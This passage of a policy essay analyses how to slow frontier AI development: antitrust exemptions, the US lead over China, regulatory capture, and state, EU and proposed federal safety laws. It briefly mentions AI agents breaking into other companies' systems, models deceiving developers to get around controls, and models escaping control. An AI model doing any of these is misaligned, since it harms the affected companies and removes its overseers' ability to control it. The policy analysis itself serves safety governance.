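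Felstead, who had warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny deters useful safety work, surveyed reforms that would create a safe harbor, a defined set of activities that developers could carry out together without that fear. Existing law offers partial models. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although customers and state governments can still sue. Under a 1993 law, companies that register a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and risk paying only actual damages, not triple damages. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used emergency powers to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision.

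*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption could profit the companies, because if they all trained new models less often, they would spend less on chips and could keep charging for old models longer. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety.

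Altman was right about evaluators and most testing, which companies can arrange separately or under shared standards. The case for an exemption is much stronger for a joint speed limit, because the companies would be agreeing to restrict what they compete on. A narrow exemption could require officials to attend the talks, publish the terms and set an end date, which would make it harder for the companies to discuss prices or exclude newcomers.

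### How much time the lead over China allows

The main objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers would not do the same. Leavy (2026) made this case in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* soon after Amodei's essay, and Trump and Sacks argued along similar lines. The strongest version of the objection accepts that AI is dangerous. If careful American companies slow down, the most capable models may come from less careful developers who answer to an authoritarian government, which could use the models for cyberattacks or military advantage. The world would then be less safe despite the slowdown.

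Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" US companies have, and that slowing by more than this lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Suppose the leader slows to a fraction *f* of its normal speed while a rival *L* months behind continues at full speed. The gap shrinks by 1 − *f* months each month and closes after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. By then, the leader is *L* months behind its original schedule, whatever the value of *f*.

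With a 12-month lead, roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate, American companies could run at half speed for two years or at 80 percent for five. Either way they gain 12 months, the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two". The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they might slow down too, which would lengthen the available time. Limits on exports of advanced chips to China could have the same effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and can afford reasonable precautions.

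Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same limit. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two sides disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to control very capable AI, and nobody has good evidence on that.

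*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questioned whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. It agreed that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asked how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a short lead matters less than Amodei thinks, democracies can give up more of it for safety. The argument is weaker if AI soon speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then mean a large gap in capability.

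Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models for such dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. A speed limit would be harder to verify, because inspectors could count missile silos but a developer can improve a model inside an ordinary data center.

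In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps in his November essay. A hotline could keep either government from mistaking an attack by runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack by the other, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a new campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

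### Whether the leaders want to stay in front

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown to keep their lead. On September 12, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. A leading company can gain from rules that hold everyone at their current speed, and a large company can afford audits and lawyers more easily than a start-up.

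The timing of Amodei's essay gave critics more reason for suspicion. Karpf noted that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. His main objection, which he would raise even if Amodei were sincere, is that a leading AI company should not decide how fast the whole industry develops the technology.

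Sacks's test is a poor way to detect insincerity. As in the two-developer table, a company that prefers joint caution may still refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal doesn't show that it is insincere. Slowing down is better evidence of a company's motives. By December, Anthropic had partly met the challenge by delaying its next model and adding the 14-day wait, and OpenAI had canceled a nearly finished product. These steps are small compared with the slowdown Amodei says the world needs, but they are hard to explain as mere lobbying.

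Anthropic's usual answer is the "Race to the Top". Amodei conceded in November that this approach works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz took the concession as a reason for Anthropic to stop pushing so hard to be first.

Whether a rule would entrench the established companies also depends on what it restricts. If every new developer needed an expensive license, they would face less competition. A speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would instead hold back Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while smaller developers caught up.

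## Laws that bind every developer

Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it chooses, and OpenAI doesn't have to adopt one. A law applies to both companies, and a court or regulator can punish either for breaking it. In the two-developer example, a large enough fine for going fast made caution the better choice whatever the rival did. But this works only if the fine is for reckless speed, and the laws now in force mostly penalize developers for failing to publish or report.

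### What the laws require

Three laws matter most to frontier developers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act share most of their wording. The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of AI and sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

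The American laws define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to train it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Generally more than 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Any size |
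| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Fines possible from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

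Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its weights and the risks of models it uses only internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

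SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model must report this only if someone is injured or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have to be reported.

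In New York, a large developer also can't operate a frontier model without filing a statement of its owners and contacts, and it must help pay for the office that enforces the law. That office can write additional reporting rules without a new vote by the legislature.

In Europe, *Article 55* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to make changes.

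### Following a policy or holding back a model

Neither American law generally forbids developers from releasing dangerous models. A California bill and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and New York removed the rule when it amended the act in March 2026.

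The law still imposes an indirect duty by holding developers to their own frameworks. Suppose Alpha's framework promises to delay any model that can help novices make biological weapons until safeguards are ready. If Alpha releases such a model anyway, the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own policy, but could not sue on that ground if the framework contained no such promise. The law therefore makes promises enforceable but also gives developers a reason to promise less.

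A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It published the new policy and a long explanation, which is all that SB 53 requires for such a change.

The European duty to reduce systemic risk applies regardless of what a company has promised. Many developers have also signed a code of practice under which they go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. No law requires a license before release, but the Commission can act afterward. On September 11, 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. However, a recall can't retrieve weights that people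 have already downloaded.

### Sixteen minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, or $3.7 million an hour. At that rate, it earns $1 million, the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, in about 16 minutes, and $3 million, New York's fine for a repeated violation, in about 49 minutes. If releasing a model one week early raises that week's revenue by 1 percent, Anthropic gains about $6 million.

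At the same rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $32 billion, so the largest EU fine would be $960 million, or 11 days of revenue. A fine of that size could change a decision to release early if the company thought the Commission was likely to impose it.

Both states had considered larger fines. California lowered its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. A court case could still drive away large customers, and people harmed by a model might use a proven violation as evidence of negligence.

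### Signs of an effect

So far, there is more evidence of the laws producing documents and inquiries than of them delaying models. OpenAI has written a separate framework to meet legal requirements. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the group said OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading. Before 2026, such a dispute would have put only the company's reputation at risk, but now the attorney general could take it to court.

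Nobody outside California's government can yet count the incidents that developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymous summaries in 2027, and New York's office must do so in 2028.

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, wrote that the office had been very cooperative until then. Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to September 1. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

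Its capacity is small, however. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a corporate blog post", according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026).

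Comparing developers' behavior before and after a law took effect can't isolate the law's influence. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks. Companies also prepare for a law before it takes effect, so the comparison misses some of its influence. In 2026, models became much more capable, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and employees publicly demanded a slower pace. Any of these could have made developers more careful. A law may even increase the number of reported incidents by creating a place to report them.

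Comparing similar companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold would be a better test, but there are too few frontier developers to do this. Researchers could instead compare practices the laws require, such as publishing risk assessments, with practices they don't regulate, such as how long a company allows for testing.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could cover the whole country, and several were proposed in 2026. The main one is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The *FRONTIER Act* would require developers to publish frameworks, as California does, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow them.

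Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would apply a stricter check to the largest developers, defined as companies that over the previous three years earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier must assess whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining danger.

This test covers more than whether a company followed its own policy. But if a model could bring billions of dollars in benefits and has an unknown chance of causing a disaster, two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because they can lose their license if a model they approved turns out to be unsafe. They keep the license if they identified the problem and the developer ignored their advice.

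The bill would also close a gap in SB 53 by making any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, whether or not it injures anyone. It went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and had not become law by early December.

Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a Senate bill in September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Jordan Mills reported. A violation lasting more than four days could cost more than the maximum fine under SB 53, and one lasting a year could cost $91 million.

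### Two proposals from developers

In June, OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law. It would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose reviews are currently voluntary, to test each frontier model before release. But the center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the requirement is therefore only as effective as the center's staff and tools. Methods for measuring loss of control and AI's ability to improve itself don't yet exist, and the center would develop them with the companies it tests.

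Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic then circulated a much more limited bill in Congress. Under it, the government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

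After Politico published this draft in October, Hashim (2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft, evaluators would need no license, and developers could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The draft would require the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

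Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. In June the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 within hours, over a weakness that Anthropic also found in rival models. A court could prevent such arbitrary orders, but a dangerous model might remain on sale while the case went on.

Hashim also found improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security and provisions on automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

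### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published six weeks after the leak, describes a more demanding law. Amodei wants it to include at least risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Unlike the other proposals, this law would directly limit how fast developers can advance.

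For the speed limit, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delay to research is shorter than the wait because developers keep using the old model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
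|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would have little effect while AI helps research only modestly. It would have much more if AI research began a runaway acceleration, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters most. With a 90-day wait, models could help build their successors at most four times a year. Because every developer would have to wait, none would lose its place to a rival that didn't. However, regulators would need to know what companies do with their internal models, so the speed limit depends on embedded evaluators or something similar.

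Anthropic described its own, much shorter wait and its work with METR as first steps toward following these principles voluntarily.

### Whether federal law should override the states

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Developers prefer one set of rules to fifty, and the Trump administration has pressed for preemption since 2025. In July of that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defense bill also failed, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*.

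President Trump then ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state laws they considered too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court. In March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Congress had not passed such a ban by early December, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January.

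The FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's October draft would all override state laws on frontier AI. Khan warned that this could leave a gap if Congress cancels the state rules before the new federal tests and auditors are ready. The October draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set or update safety standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak.

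In November, Amodei took a different position from his company's draft. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agreed on both points but would accept narrow preemption of state rules on matters the federal law already covers.

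### Small firms, old thresholds and foreign rivals

Current American laws largely spare small companies the paperwork and audits that opponents worry will keep them out. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish some basic facts about its models and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework, and the main fines don't apply to it. Khan's more specific concern is that the cost of audits and tests could hold back a start-up just as it catches up with the leaders. Legislators could reduce that problem by phasing in the duties or paying for a new company's first assessment.

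Exempting small companies leaves a gap, because a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. The computing threshold will also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years and fall outside SB 53. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, although better methods would require lowering it. Still, before training starts, a developer can calculate how much computing power it will use but often can't predict what the model will be able to do.

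The objection about China has little force against most existing duties, because publishing a framework or reporting an accident barely slows a company down. The laws also cover foreign developers that offer their models in New York or the EU, though officials would struggle to punish a company that has no business there and posts its weights online. A speed limit, however, could use up part of the American lead. Amodei therefore proposes combining it with tighter controls on chips for China, and he supports three bills for that purpose.

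Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic supported SB 53, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The industry as a whole was evidently not trying to use the law to shut out competitors. Capture could instead produce weak rules, and the October draft, with its unlicensed evaluators and fixed standards, shows that danger more clearly. Independent funding for evaluators and public consultation before rules change would make capture harder, but officials will still depend on the companies for much of what they know about unreleased models.
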